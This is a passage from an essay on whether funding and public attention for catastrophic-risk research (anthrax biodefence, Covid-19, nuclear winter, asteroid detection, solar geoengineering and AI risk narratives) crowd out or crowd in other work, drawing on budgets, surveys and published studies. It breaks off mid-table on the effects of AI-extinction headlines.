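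Scientists blamed biosecurity rules for the loss of efficiency. Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, reports that some researchers said paperwork had doubled the time their projects took, and that research money was going to guards, cameras and walls. An army virologist said that newcomers now waited six to nine months to start work in a high-containment laboratory, whereas she had waited about a month in 1998. But Morse warns that the rules alone don't explain the loss. Developing a vaccine produces fewer papers than basic research does, and a field that takes in so much money so quickly will probably fund some weaker projects. Whatever the causes, anthrax research grew much less than the budget did.

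### How Covid-19 moved research

The best-known complaint about research during the pandemic was its "covidisation", meaning that scientists, grants and journals turned to Covid-19 at the expense of everything else. Riccaboni and Verginer (2022), in *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research*, measured this with 3.6 million life science papers published in 2019 and 2020. They grouped the papers under 28,318 subject headings from the US National Library of Medicine, such as "Quarantine" or "Vaping", and worked out how closely each heading was related to Covid-19:

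relatedness = 2020 papers with both this heading and a Covid-19 heading / all 2020 papers with this heading

"Ageusia", the loss of taste, scored 96 per cent. It had been a heading since 1991, but nobody could have known in 2019 that it would matter in a pandemic.

Riccaboni and Verginer then used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the changes in two groups over the same period. Monthly output under related and unrelated headings followed similar trends before January 2020 and diverged sharply afterwards. In the table, "unrelated" headings score below 20 per cent and "closely related" ones above 80 per cent. The last column shows growth relative to the unrelated headings.

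| Type of output | Change, unrelated headings | Relative growth, closely related headings |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | −10% | 6.6 times |
| Papers weighted by journal impact | −16% | 8.7 times |
| Papers on clinical trials | −24% | 2.1 times |
| Papers that list a grant | −13% | 3.5 times |
| Papers that list a grant from before 2019 | −23% | 3.1 times |
| Papers free to read in PubMed Central | +5% | 6.2 times |

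A second version of the model, which treats relatedness as a continuous scale, estimates a 12 per cent fall in unrelated papers. The 23 per cent figure for older grants comes from the regression coefficient, although the article's text gives 13 per cent.

The design measures the gap between the two groups well, but it measures displacement less well. The fall under unrelated headings is a comparison of 2020 with 2019, so anything else that happened in 2020 could have contributed to it. Researchers lost access to hospitals, and sponsors had suspended about 1,200 clinical trials by July. Many of those trials would have stopped even if no government had funded Covid-19 research, so the 24 per cent fall in trial papers is a poor guide to the effect of funding.

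The growth figures are also partly circular. Riccaboni and Verginer calculated relatedness from the same 2020 papers whose growth they were measuring, so a heading that happened to attract many Covid-19 papers would automatically count as closely related. Covid-19 research clearly grew enormously, but the exact multiple for related subjects is less informative than it seems.

Most papers published in 2020 reported work that scientists had begun earlier, so a fall within months must partly reflect what people were writing up and what journals were accepting, rather than a drop in experiments. Journals fast-tracked papers on Covid-19, and space in the leading ones is limited, which may be why output weighted by journal impact fell more than the plain count. Riccaboni and Verginer also cite a study by Shan and colleagues, who found that top clinical journals published fewer articles on other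 subjects as their Covid-19 articles increased. A drop in experiments would appear in later years, which the data don't cover.

The grants are more informative about funding. Riccaboni and Verginer counted a grant as older if its number had appeared in a paper between 2010 and 2018. The number of papers listing such grants grew about threefold on subjects closely related to Covid-19, relative to unrelated subjects. The researchers conclude that money awarded for other purposes largely paid for Covid-19 research. Some of this was surely diversion, but a virologist who used a 2016 coronavirus grant to study Covid-19 was doing what the grant was for. And older grants appeared less often in papers on unrelated subjects partly because grants expire, and a grant from before 2019 will usually produce fewer papers in 2020 than in 2019.

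After the anthrax attacks, biodefence had a separate appropriation, and NIAID's ordinary budget kept growing beside it. Covid-19 research started before much new money could reach laboratories, so scientists used the grants, staff and equipment they already had. An emergency budget protects related research better if it comes with its own staff and laboratories, or at least if older grants can't be spent on the emergency, though few people would have wanted that restriction in 2020.

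### Money for worse pandemics

Once the Covid-19 pandemic had begun, it was the central problem, and the tail risk was a worse pandemic, including one engineered deliberately. Research on Covid-19 therefore does not count as tail-risk research here, but a surge in its funding could help with worse pandemics by paying for vaccine methods, surveillance and the training of virologists.

Some figures from 2020 suggest that the benefit to related subjects was narrow at first. Papers under the heading "Betacoronavirus", the genus that includes the Covid-19 virus, reached 36,909 that year, and their number weighted by journal impact grew about a hundredfold. "Alphacoronavirus", a sister genus, had 188 papers and no growth. Headings with a relatedness of 20 to 80 per cent grew by about 18 per cent relative to unrelated ones, or about 7 per cent in absolute terms. One year of data is too little to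 judge whether scientists later applied what they had learned to other viruses.

In the United States, money for rare emergencies faded in the years after the anthrax attacks. In 2017, Watson and Watson reported significant cuts to many health security programmes over the previous decade and expected funding to fall by almost $800 million that year. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018) describes the first Trump administration's request for another cut, of $636 million, a little over a year before Covid-19 appeared.

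Even research on Covid-19 lost federal funding soon after the pandemic. *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans' lung health* lists it among the subjects affected in 2025, when the second Trump administration cancelled thousands of research grants. Courts reversed some or most of the cancellations, but an interrupted clinical trial can't always resume.

Congress has protected the NIH's total budget. The administration asked to cut it by about 40 per cent for 2026, but in February 2026 Congress approved $47.2 billion, a rise of $400 million. According to *John Edward Fogarty*, an article on the threat to the NIH's centre for international health research, Congress also wrote hundreds of spending amounts for particular programmes into the law, in effect earmarking much of the budget. In April the administration again proposed a cut, to $41 billion for 2027.

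None of these totals separates out current funding for research on engineered pathogens or on natural pandemics far deadlier than Covid-19. The nearest category in Watson and Watson's accounts, bioterrorism, also includes anthrax, and they noted that neither Congress nor the White House budget office tracked health security spending as a whole. Research on the worst pandemics could therefore have fallen steeply, or risen, while the NIH budget stayed stable. The cancelled Covid-19 grants are a bad sign, because research on a disease that had recently killed millions of people ought to be easier to defend in a budget dispute than research on one that doesn't yet exist.

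## Nuclear winter and asteroid impacts: small research efforts beside large government budgets

The United States government owns thousands of nuclear warheads and has also paid for much of the research on whether using them could severely damage the world's climate. If that research finds a grave danger, the source is the government's own weapons. NASA, the American space agency, has no such conflict of interest in looking for asteroids, because no government created that hazard. Since 2005, a law has also set NASA a numerical target for finding asteroids, while research on nuclear winter has never had such a target. Both fields are small beside very large government budgets, so comparing them gives some idea of how a funder's interests and a legal duty each affect research.

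### How a nuclear war could cause famine

According to the nuclear winter hypothesis, the worst effects of a nuclear war could come from smoke. Bombs dropped on cities start fires, and burning buildings, plastics and fuel give off black soot. Hot air carries some of it several kilometres up. Sunlight then heats the soot, and it rises into the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out. The climate scientist Alan Robock estimates, according to a Rutgers University article by Kurtulik, that two-thirds of the soot falls out in seven years and two-thirds of the remainder in the next seven, leaving about a ninth after fourteen. The soot dims the sunlight, the land cools, and harvests fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

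The severity depends on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which is roughly a product of five quantities:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel burned × soot per tonne burned × share of soot that rises high enough

If each of these could be half or twice its best estimate, the true total could be anywhere from 1/32 to 32 times the estimate. Some of the errors would probably cancel out, but even small differences in assumptions about how cities burn can produce very different climate projections.

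The name "nuclear winter" comes from a 1983 paper in *Science* by Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan, known as TTAPS after their initials. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) reviews the research that followed. In the main TTAPS scenario, a 5,000-megaton war cooled the land to −20 °C after about a month, and temperatures stayed below average for 300 days. The model was crude because it treated the planet as either all land or all ocean, and so left out the heat that land receives from the oceans. Later models gave less extreme results. A study in the 2000s found that a large war would cool the world by 7 to 8 °C for years, and another found cooling of about 1.25 °C for a war between India and Pakistan.

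### Government research in the 1980s

For almost four decades, military research on nuclear weapons overlooked the smoke from the fires they would start. *Nuclear Winter* (1986), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, describes two standard official studies from the 1970s that covered blast, radioactive fallout and damage to the ozone layer, but not smoke. Paul Crutzen and John Birks first estimated the smoke's effect in 1982, for a series of studies that a Swedish environmental journal had commissioned. According to a history that Portside published, the possibility of a large effect on the climate had never occurred to Edward Teller, one of the most influential figures in American weapons research.

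However, several of the people who studied the question worked at mainstream institutions. Three of the five TTAPS authors worked at NASA. The agency seems to have been uneasy about their involvement, since Kurtulik reports that it forbade them to use the term "nuclear war", which led them to coin "nuclear winter".

Government funding came quickly. The Department of Defense asked the National Academy of Sciences for an assessment in early 1983, months before the TTAPS paper came out. Defense, the Department of Energy and the NSF spent a combined $3.5 million on nuclear winter research in fiscal 1985. An interagency committee then drafted options for expanding the work in 1986. The table groups the items in GAO's account of those options.

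| Subject | Spent in 1985 ($ thousand) | Extra for 1986, middle option | Extra for 1986, largest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling of atmosphere and climate | 1,750 | 1,700 | 4,400 |
| Fires and smoke | 1,450 | 1,700 | 4,650 |
| Impacts | 50 | 200 | 500 |
| Other, including coordination | 250 | 400 | 950 |
| Total | 3,500 | 4,000 | 10,500 |

The government approved an extra $2 million, half the amount in the middle option, and didn't say how to divide it. Some scientists doubted that this would pay for useful experiments on large fires, which cost between $400,000 and $1 million each. The gap was worse in research on biological impacts, which had received 1.4 per cent of the agencies' 1985 spending. White House science officials told GAO that biological effects were of secondary importance, yet famine would cause most of the deaths in a nuclear winter. In September 1985 an international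 team published an 859-page report on the subject, and the Los Angeles Times (1985) quotes one member as saying that the world after a nuclear war would look more like famine-stricken Ethiopia and Sudan than like Hiroshima.

All the government's money for nuclear winter research came out of the three agencies' other activities, so tail-risk research displaced a small amount of mainstream research. But nuclear winter had no budget line of its own, so an agency could end its share of the work without asking permission.

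Congress required the Department of Defense only to write reports reviewing the science and its implications for policy, and it asked for a second after the first attempt. The first, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985), treated nuclear winter as one more reason to deter the Soviet Union and presented President Reagan's planned missile shield as a step towards avoiding the danger. It thus supported the department's existing policies. Carl Sagan, the best known of the TTAPS authors, likewise found support for the deep cuts in weapons that he favoured. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* describes a more awkward finding, that American planners did not consider how much smoke their targets would produce.

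The government's interest in its weapons didn't determine what its scientists found. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American warheads, reached results in "qualitative accord" with the TTAPS paper on nuclear winter while Edward Teller, a founder of the laboratory, was looking for ways to refute it. The government's influence is clearer in which questions it funded and in what officials did with the results.

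### The quiet years and the private grants

Publications on nuclear winter peaked soon after 1983, fell to one or two a year by 1987, and all but stopped from 1994 to 2006. Scouras and colleagues think the main reason was the end of the Cold War. That explains the lack of publications after 1994 better than the earlier decline. Most of that decline happened four years before the Soviet Union dissolved, while the agencies still intended to fund research until 1990. Perhaps researchers had already written the papers that needed only a climate model and a few assumptions, and the budget was too small for the fire research that should have come next. Scouras and colleagues also found only eleven comprehensive studies from the whole period, so these trends rest on small numbers.

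Nuclear winter research peaked during Reagan's military build-up, when we would expect the least of it if weapons spending had crowded it out. Weapons spending and the research both rose when people feared nuclear war and fell when they stopped. As with climate targets and clean energy, a common cause explains the pattern at least as well as any effect of one budget on the other.

The revival began when Toon and Turco, who had worked on the original paper, approached Robock at a scientific conference and suggested studying a war between India and Pakistan. Robock had published on nuclear winter in 1984, using a model he had built to study volcanoes. Mainstream atmospheric science had employed such researchers during the years when nobody funded work on nuclear winter. General research money also helped, because the NSF grants that supported the new studies were not specifically for nuclear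 winter.

Private and foreign funders then took over much of the cost. A Swiss government task force on disarmament and a Swedish physicians' group each paid for a study. The largest sums came from Open Philanthropy, an American foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its *Rutgers University Nuclear Conflict Climate Modeling* records a three-year grant of $2,982,206, made in 2017 to Robock's university for work that he and Toon would lead. Most of the money supported graduate students and junior researchers, who are hard to attract to a small field. Open Philanthropy later added $3 million. The *FLI September 2022 Newsletter* announced a programme of at least $3 million from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks.

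These three commitments come to about $9 million, or roughly $1 million a year since 2017. The government's 1986 budget of $5.5 million, about $16 million in today's money, was more than the private programmes have promised altogether. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years, or about $95 billion a year. Most of that buys and operates submarines, missiles, bombers and warheads, and very little of it pays for work that would compete for crop modellers. Money was not the constraint, since a thousandth of one per cent of the nuclear budget, about $950,000 a year, would nearly double the private funding.

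### What other sciences supplied

Researchers on nuclear winter have borrowed most of their tools from other fields. Recent studies have used the same American climate model as the best-known simulation of Atlantic circulation collapse, and a project listed by the Future of Life Institute uses that model's British counterpart. Robock's team also drew on research into forest fires, city weather, crops and fisheries. None of these tools came from nuclear weapons programmes, so weather and climate budgets did most to crowd in this research.

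The borrowed tools are much better at some steps than others. A committee reviewed the whole chain from explosion to famine in the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). It judged that scientists simulate the climate relatively well but know much less about how the weapons would be used, how fires would behave, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. Researchers also know more about what could burn in forests and countryside than in city centres and industrial districts, presumably because wildfires happen every year and give governments a reason to map the vegetation. Hardly anybody outside this field needs to know how much soot a modern city would give off after a nuclear attack.

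Private money has filled some of the gap in research on how nuclear winter would affect food supply, fisheries, the oceans and the economy. Scouras and colleagues credit the first Open Philanthropy grant with many papers on these subjects, to which the government gave $50,000 in 1985.

### Is the hypothesis too doubtful to fund?

Low funding might simply reflect a reasonable belief that nuclear winter won't happen. The most serious challenge to the theory came in 2018 from Los Alamos National Laboratory, another designer of American warheads. Mills and colleagues had earlier simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found cooling of 1.1 °C in the first year and 1.6 °C at its worst, five years later. Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the same war with the same climate model, but found a modest effect in the first few years and no nuclear winter in any simulation.

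The results differed because Reisner and colleagues simulated how a fire spreads and how high its smoke rises, and found that much less soot reached the stratosphere. Robock, Toon and Bardeen replied that the simulated fire was not typical of a densely populated Indian or Pakistani city. With more to burn, separate fires might merge into a firestorm, a huge fire that draws in wind from all sides and can send soot far higher. Researchers at Livermore then ran their own simulations and found a stronger effect on the climate than Los Alamos had, but it wore off sooner than in the study by Mills and colleagues.

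We can't settle the dispute by looking at who has an interest in the answer. Los Alamos and Livermore both design warheads, yet they disagreed. Robock can point to who employs his critics, but they can point to his campaigning for a worldwide ban on nuclear weapons. The laboratories did have the means to simulate fires in detail, and their studies made it much clearer what the two sides disagree about.

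The doubts about the science are real, but they don't explain the funding history well. The science was weaker in 1985, when Congress was holding hearings and the agencies were increasing their spending. And a funder who is unsure whether a war would starve billions of people has more reason to pay for fire experiments than one who already knows. Scouras and colleagues suggest another reason for the lack of interest: nobody could agree on what to do about the findings. A government has little reason to fund research it does not intend to act on. The obvious remedies were very deep cuts in arsenals or an end to targeting cities, and American officials feared that either might weaken deterrence. Publicising the danger might also weaken it, if an enemy concluded that the United States would not dare to use its weapons.

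### The report of 2025 and the United Nations panel

Congress returned to the subject in its defence act for fiscal 2021, which ordered the National Academies study. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, paid for it. The committee had access to classified information for part of its work. It did no modelling of its own, and radioactive fallout was outside its remit, so the study sets out what scientists don't know. The committee supplied four scenarios (2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads) as starting points for future modelling, and called for researchers to compare their models in a coordinated way, as climate scientists already do.

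Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects of nuclear war* reports the committee's advice to pay less attention to extreme cases. Arsenals are much smaller than in the 1980s, and some older studies assumed wars with more warheads than now exist. That could justify the advice, though it could also be a way for the NNSA, a weapons agency, to steer research away from the tail. An exchange of 2,000 warheads is still extreme by any ordinary standard. The committee's more worrying proposal is for the NNSA to convene the experts who write more detailed scenarios and to coordinate the mapping of fuel in cities. The agency has the secret data and the specialists, but it would also have a say in the assumptions that matter most.

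The UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war in December 2024, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The panel has 21 members and is due to report in 2027. The United Nations says that its last broad study of this kind dates from 1988. UNA-UK, a British group that supports the UN, counts 144 countries in favour of the panel. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* reports that only France, Russia and the United Kingdom, all nuclear powers, voted against it. The United States abstained and China voted in favour.

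The panel is independent of the nuclear powers but not necessarily neutral. The Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* quotes one member, Tomonaga, who hopes to show "that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", which is one of the questions the panel is supposed to examine. But its membership is mixed, and includes a scientist from Los Alamos, according to New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*. The panel will mostly review existing papers, so it can't replace the missing fire experiments.

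### NASA's search for asteroids

The search for asteroids began with a more manageable task. In 1998, under pressure from Congress, NASA set a goal of finding within ten years 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, which are large enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. It met the goal a few years late but at little cost, partly because big asteroids are bright and so easier to find. One of the most productive searches used telescope technology that the Air Force had developed to track satellites.

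In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. A 140-metre asteroid is about (1,000/140)² ≈ 51 times fainter than a one-kilometre asteroid of the same material at the same distance, because it has less area to reflect sunlight. Its impact could devastate a region but would not threaten civilisation, so the law moved the search away from the extreme tail, which NASA had largely dealt with.

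NASA missed the deadline, having found only about two-fifths of the asteroids by the end of 2020. Congress had set no penalty and had not provided enough money. Four years after the law, NASA was still spending only about $4 million a year on the search. Spending rose to about $40 million by 2014, but at least two things besides the law could explain the increase. President Obama wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid, which required finding suitable ones, and in 2013 a small asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured well over a thousand people.

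The wider space programme helped the search for asteroids considerably. NASA launched the WISE telescope in 2009 to map the sky in infrared light for astronomers, and later revived it to look for asteroids. That experience informed NEO Surveyor, an infrared telescope designed specifically for the search, which can detect the heat of dark asteroids that reflect little sunlight. The Johns Hopkins laboratory that published the review by Scouras and colleagues also built DART, a spacecraft that NASA deliberately crashed into the small asteroid Dimorphos in September 2022. DART cost roughly $325 million, and a country without a planetary science programme could hardly have built it. The crash shortened the asteroid's orbit around a larger companion by about 33 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success.

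### Competition inside NASA

The same programme also competed with the asteroid search for funds. Bloomberg Government's *NASA Plans Cuts, Delay for Mission to Find Dangerous Asteroids* reports that in March 2022 the Biden administration requested only $39.9 million for NEO Surveyor and proposed delaying it by two years. According to SpaceNews, NASA said it needed the delay "to support higher priority missions", including one to bring back rocks from Mars and another to Jupiter's moon Europa. This is unusually direct evidence of crowding out, because NASA itself said where it wanted the money to go.

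Weeks later, the survey in which planetary scientists advise NASA on priorities for the coming decade endorsed the telescope, so the field as a whole was not to blame for the delay. Congress also objected to the delay, and wrote into law that the telescope should be ready to launch by 30 March 2026 "or the earliest practicable date". It then provided too little money to meet the 2026 date, and the extra phrase made the delay lawful. All this happened in the year of DART's success, so even that success did not protect the next project.

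The telescope's prospects have improved since then. The Space Review puts its cost at $1.2 billion. It also reports that NASA told a House hearing in 2025 that the telescope could launch as early as autumn 2027, ahead of the official deadline of June 2028. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* describes broad support from both parties. Asteroids had recently been in the news, so fear of an impact may again have helped the telescope.

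The clearest sign of protection is in NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025), which sets out the second Trump administration's request. The first column of figures is the earlier budget NASA gives for comparison.

| Budget line | Earlier budget ($ million) | Request for 2026 ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All planetary science | 2,764.3 | 1,891.3 | −32% |
| Planetary defence | 296.7 | 304.2 | +3% |
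| of which NEO Surveyor | 255.7 | 266.3 | +4% |
| of which everything else | 41.0 | 37.9 | −8% |

Planetary defence's share of the planetary science budget would have risen from 11 to 16 per cent, mostly because the rest of the budget would have shrunk. All of the increase in planetary defence funding was for one telescope. Everything else in planetary defence, including the searches from the ground, would have received about as much as all of planetary defence did in 2014, without adjusting for inflation. NASA planned for planetary defence funding to fall to $81 million in 2028, once most of the spending on the telescope was over.

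These were requests, and Congress decides what NASA gets. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Key Senators Agree NASA FY2027 Budget Request Inadequate*, the administration again asked for deep cuts to science for 2027, which one senator said would take science funding below its 2007 level. The Planetary Society complains in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* that the new request leaves out what NASA spent in the last completed year, so outsiders can't check which budget lines are rising or falling.

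### What a duty and a willing host can do

NASA's record suggests that an institution can neglect a danger even when it has no reason to hide it. Finding asteroids earns the agency public goodwill, but in 2022 it still prioritized missions to Mars and Europa. The NNSA has worse incentives, because evidence for nuclear winter would strengthen the case for reducing the arsenal it exists to maintain. Similarly, some findings about the dangers of AI models could hurt the companies that make them. The NNSA has still paid for important studies, though Congress ordered the latest one. An outside order seems to matter more when the institution has something to lose, because without one it can leave the question unstudied.

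The 2005 law alone did not protect the search, since it provided no money and for years NASA spent very little on meeting it. But its 90 per cent target let supporters of NEO Surveyor show how far NASA still had to go. The telescope also had its own budget line, so they could see when somebody tried to cut it. Nuclear winter research had neither a target nor its own budget line in the 1980s, and its funding disappeared without a public decision to end it.

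The number is useful because astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they have missed. Suppose a new survey spots 100 asteroids of the right size and 45 of them are already in the catalogue. The catalogue is probably about 45 per cent complete, or somewhat less, because bright asteroids are more likely to appear in both the survey and the catalogue. No such calculation exists for nuclear winter. Nobody can burn a city as an experiment or count the famines that were avoided, and more research could widen the range of estimates.

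But anyone could check whether some parts of the research had been done, even though scientists would still disagree about the climate after a nuclear war. Congress could require the NNSA to map, by a certain date, what would burn in fifty large cities, or to pay for ten large fire experiments and publish the measurements. At GAO's prices, ten experiments would have cost $4 million to $10 million in the 1980s, or very roughly $12 million to $30 million today.

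## Whether attention to one danger displaces attention to another

Money for asteroid searches rose after the Chelyabinsk explosion, and research on nuclear winter rose and fell with the fear of nuclear war. If funding follows fear, it matters whether people who become more afraid of one danger become less afraid of others. Critics of research on extreme AI risks often assume that they do, so that every headline about human extinction draws concern away from problems such as biased software. Some supporters assume that alarm about one danger from AI makes people take the others more seriously.

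The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people have a limited emotional capacity for worry, so a new threat lowers their concern about old ones. The psychologist Elke Weber developed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress*, a 2026 paper, contrasts it with affect generalisation, in which worry about one threat increases worry about others. People may also deliberately put off a slow problem while they deal with an urgent one, without becoming less worried about the slow one.

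### Climate concern during the pandemic

Covid-19 was an unusually good test because it frightened almost everybody at once and was unrelated to trends in climate opinion. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*. Earlier work had found that the 2008 recession reduced concern about climate change, so a pandemic with a lockdown ought to have reduced it further.

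Concern about climate change hardly changed. Three of the four measures of its perceived seriousness showed no significant difference. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. After three months of lockdown, 55 per cent considered it a bigger threat to the world's future than Covid-19, and 33 per cent thought the reverse.

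The fourteen months between the surveys also included large climate protests and the Australian wildfires, which could have raised concern about climate change and hidden a fall in it. But respondents who had heard about these events did not change their views any more than those who hadn't. Evensen and his co-authors suggest that climate change may have become a permanent worry for many people in Britain, which would also explain the contrast with 2008.

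The topics people discussed changed much more. In about 124 million British tweets, the share that included the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before March 2020 to 0.064 per cent in the following months. Growth in the total number of tweets can't explain much of this drop. Tweets containing "covid" made up 1.5 per cent of the total, and adding that many tweets without changing the rest would have reduced the climate share only to about 0.143 per cent. To halve the share, the total number of tweets would have had to double. People seem to have talked less about the climate, though lockdowns had also stopped the street protests that prompted discussion of it.

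Sisco, Constantino and colleagues studied worry and attention separately in *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020). From December 2019 to August 2020 they surveyed people in Beijing, Shanghai, Milan, Rome, Dallas and New York, and collected 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. In the published article, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), they conclude that as attention to and worry about Covid-19 increased, attention to climate change decreased but worry about climate change did not. They see good evidence for a finite pool of attention and little for a finite pool of worry.

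The survey effects behind this conclusion are small. According to the supplement to an earlier version of the study, which covers 15,271 responses, worry about climate change rose by 0.01 points for each unit increase in the logarithm of daily Covid-19 cases, while the amount people thought about it fell by 0.01. If the logarithms are natural, an increase from one case a day to 10,000 would change either answer by about 0.09 points. How much people discussed the climate did not change significantly. The model also includes a steady trend over time, which shows climate worry falling by at least a tenth of a point over the period. If the pandemic caused a gradual decline in all six cities, that decline would be part of this trend, so the model can't rule out such an effect.

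The researchers also surveyed 5,059 Americans in April 2020. Those more worried about Covid-19 were much more worried about the climate too, even among people with similar politics, age and income. That could just mean that anxious people worry about everything. The six-city survey provides stronger evidence, because people whose worry about Covid-19 increased also tended to become more worried about the climate.

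In the weeks when attention to Covid-19 was highest, newspapers and Twitter users paid less attention to climate change and terrorism but more to the economy, which the pandemic was damaging. Attention to a mainstream danger may therefore increase attention to catastrophes that people see as connected to it and reduce attention to those that seem separate.

Beiser-McGrath (2022), in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, also used British panel data but found that concern fell. In *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, Smirnov and Hsieh of Stony Brook University analysed nearly 19 million tweets and found that people tweeted less about the climate when Covid-19 cases and deaths were higher. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022) reports that the remaining climate tweets also expressed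 less fear and anger. Their later study, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19*, found that the effect on worry was stronger in 2020 than in the next two years.

The surveys are a better guide to worry than the tweets, because someone who is still worried about the climate may think it tactless to say so in public during a wave of deaths. Together, the studies suggest that a new emergency reduces attention to older dangers for a year or two, and has a small and uncertain effect on how much people worry about them.

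### Geoengineering and the fear of distraction

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for example with fine particles released into the stratosphere. Supporters of research on it often present it as a last resort in case warming becomes extreme. Opponents fear that the mere prospect of it will weaken support for cutting emissions. Economists call this kind of effect moral hazard. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument*, a British study from 2014, gives the example of a well-insured shopkeeper who takes less care to lock up at night.

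The participants in that study read an argument that geoengineering creates a moral hazard or that it doesn't, and found the moral hazard argument more convincing. People who doubted climate change were more likely to say that the prospect of geoengineering would reduce their own efforts. But these answers are predictions about their own behavior, and they may act differently.

In an experiment with more than 650 people in Germany, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) let participants spend money on offsetting carbon emissions, after telling some of them about putting particles into the stratosphere. Those who were told spent more on offsets, apparently because the technology alarmed them. In a study of 3,000 people in the United States and England, Kahan and colleagues (2015) found that learning about geoengineering made people with opposing outlooks less divided over whether to believe climate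 science.

The clearest result in the other direction concerns a related technology, carbon dioxide removal. When Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) described ways of doing this to American adults, some of the descriptions made climate change seem less threatening, which reduced support for cutting emissions, especially among conservatives. People may worry less about climate change when a remedy sounds safe and more when it sounds desperate. If so, research that made solar geoengineering look safer could create a moral hazard that the solar geoengineering experiments did not find. Those experiments also tested members of the public, whereas opponents' most serious fear is that governments and oil companies will use geoengineering as an excuse to delay cutting emissions.

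This fear has held back field research. Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was meant to release at most about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon some 20 kilometres up and measure how the particles behaved. The first flight, planned for northern Sweden in June 2021, would only have tested the equipment, without releasing any dust. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and several Swedish environmental groups objected that the technology could undermine the effort to stop using fossil fuels and that nobody had consulted them. The project's advisory committee recommended waiting until the Swedish public had been heard, and Harvard ended the project in 2024 without a flight.

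The main objection to Harvard's experiment was to what the research might lead to, not to the dust, so a smaller experiment would not have met it. *Towards legitimacy of the solar geoengineering research enterprise* explains that opponents often see a slippery slope from research to use, since investment creates momentum and researchers have in the past become advocates for the technologies they study. They also worry about being locked in, because the particles soon fall out of the atmosphere and a programme would have to keep replacing them. If it suddenly stopped, the warming it had masked would return quickly. A funder who accepts these arguments has a reason to refuse even a cheap, physically harmless test.

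Here the belief that attention is limited seems to have reduced tail-risk research, whether or not the belief is true. This kind of crowding out is unusual because it arose from fears of losing public support for clean energy, rather than from competition for money or staff. However, the lack of consultation was a separate and reasonable objection, and SCoPEx might have survived if its organisers had addressed it early.

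The British government has since taken a different view. In 2025 ARIA, the agency that funds the early warning system for tipping points, announced £56.8 million for Exploring Climate Cooling, a programme with a few small outdoor experiments. One project proposed to expose milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere inside a balloon's payload and then bring them back. ARIA required environmental assessments and local consultation before any outdoor test. It also excluded deployment, which addresses part of the slippery-slope objection, though a later government could still use what the researchers learn.

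### Extinction headlines and everyday harms from AI

The dispute over AI resembles the one over geoengineering. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. The editorial described narratives about existential risks, such as human extinction, as unconstructive fearmongering.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives reduce concern about present dangers in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants in the treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions, all about existential risks, all about immediate harms or all about AI's benefits. A control group read none.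 Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in content.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines on these ratings. The last column gives p-values adjusted for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

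| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
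| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

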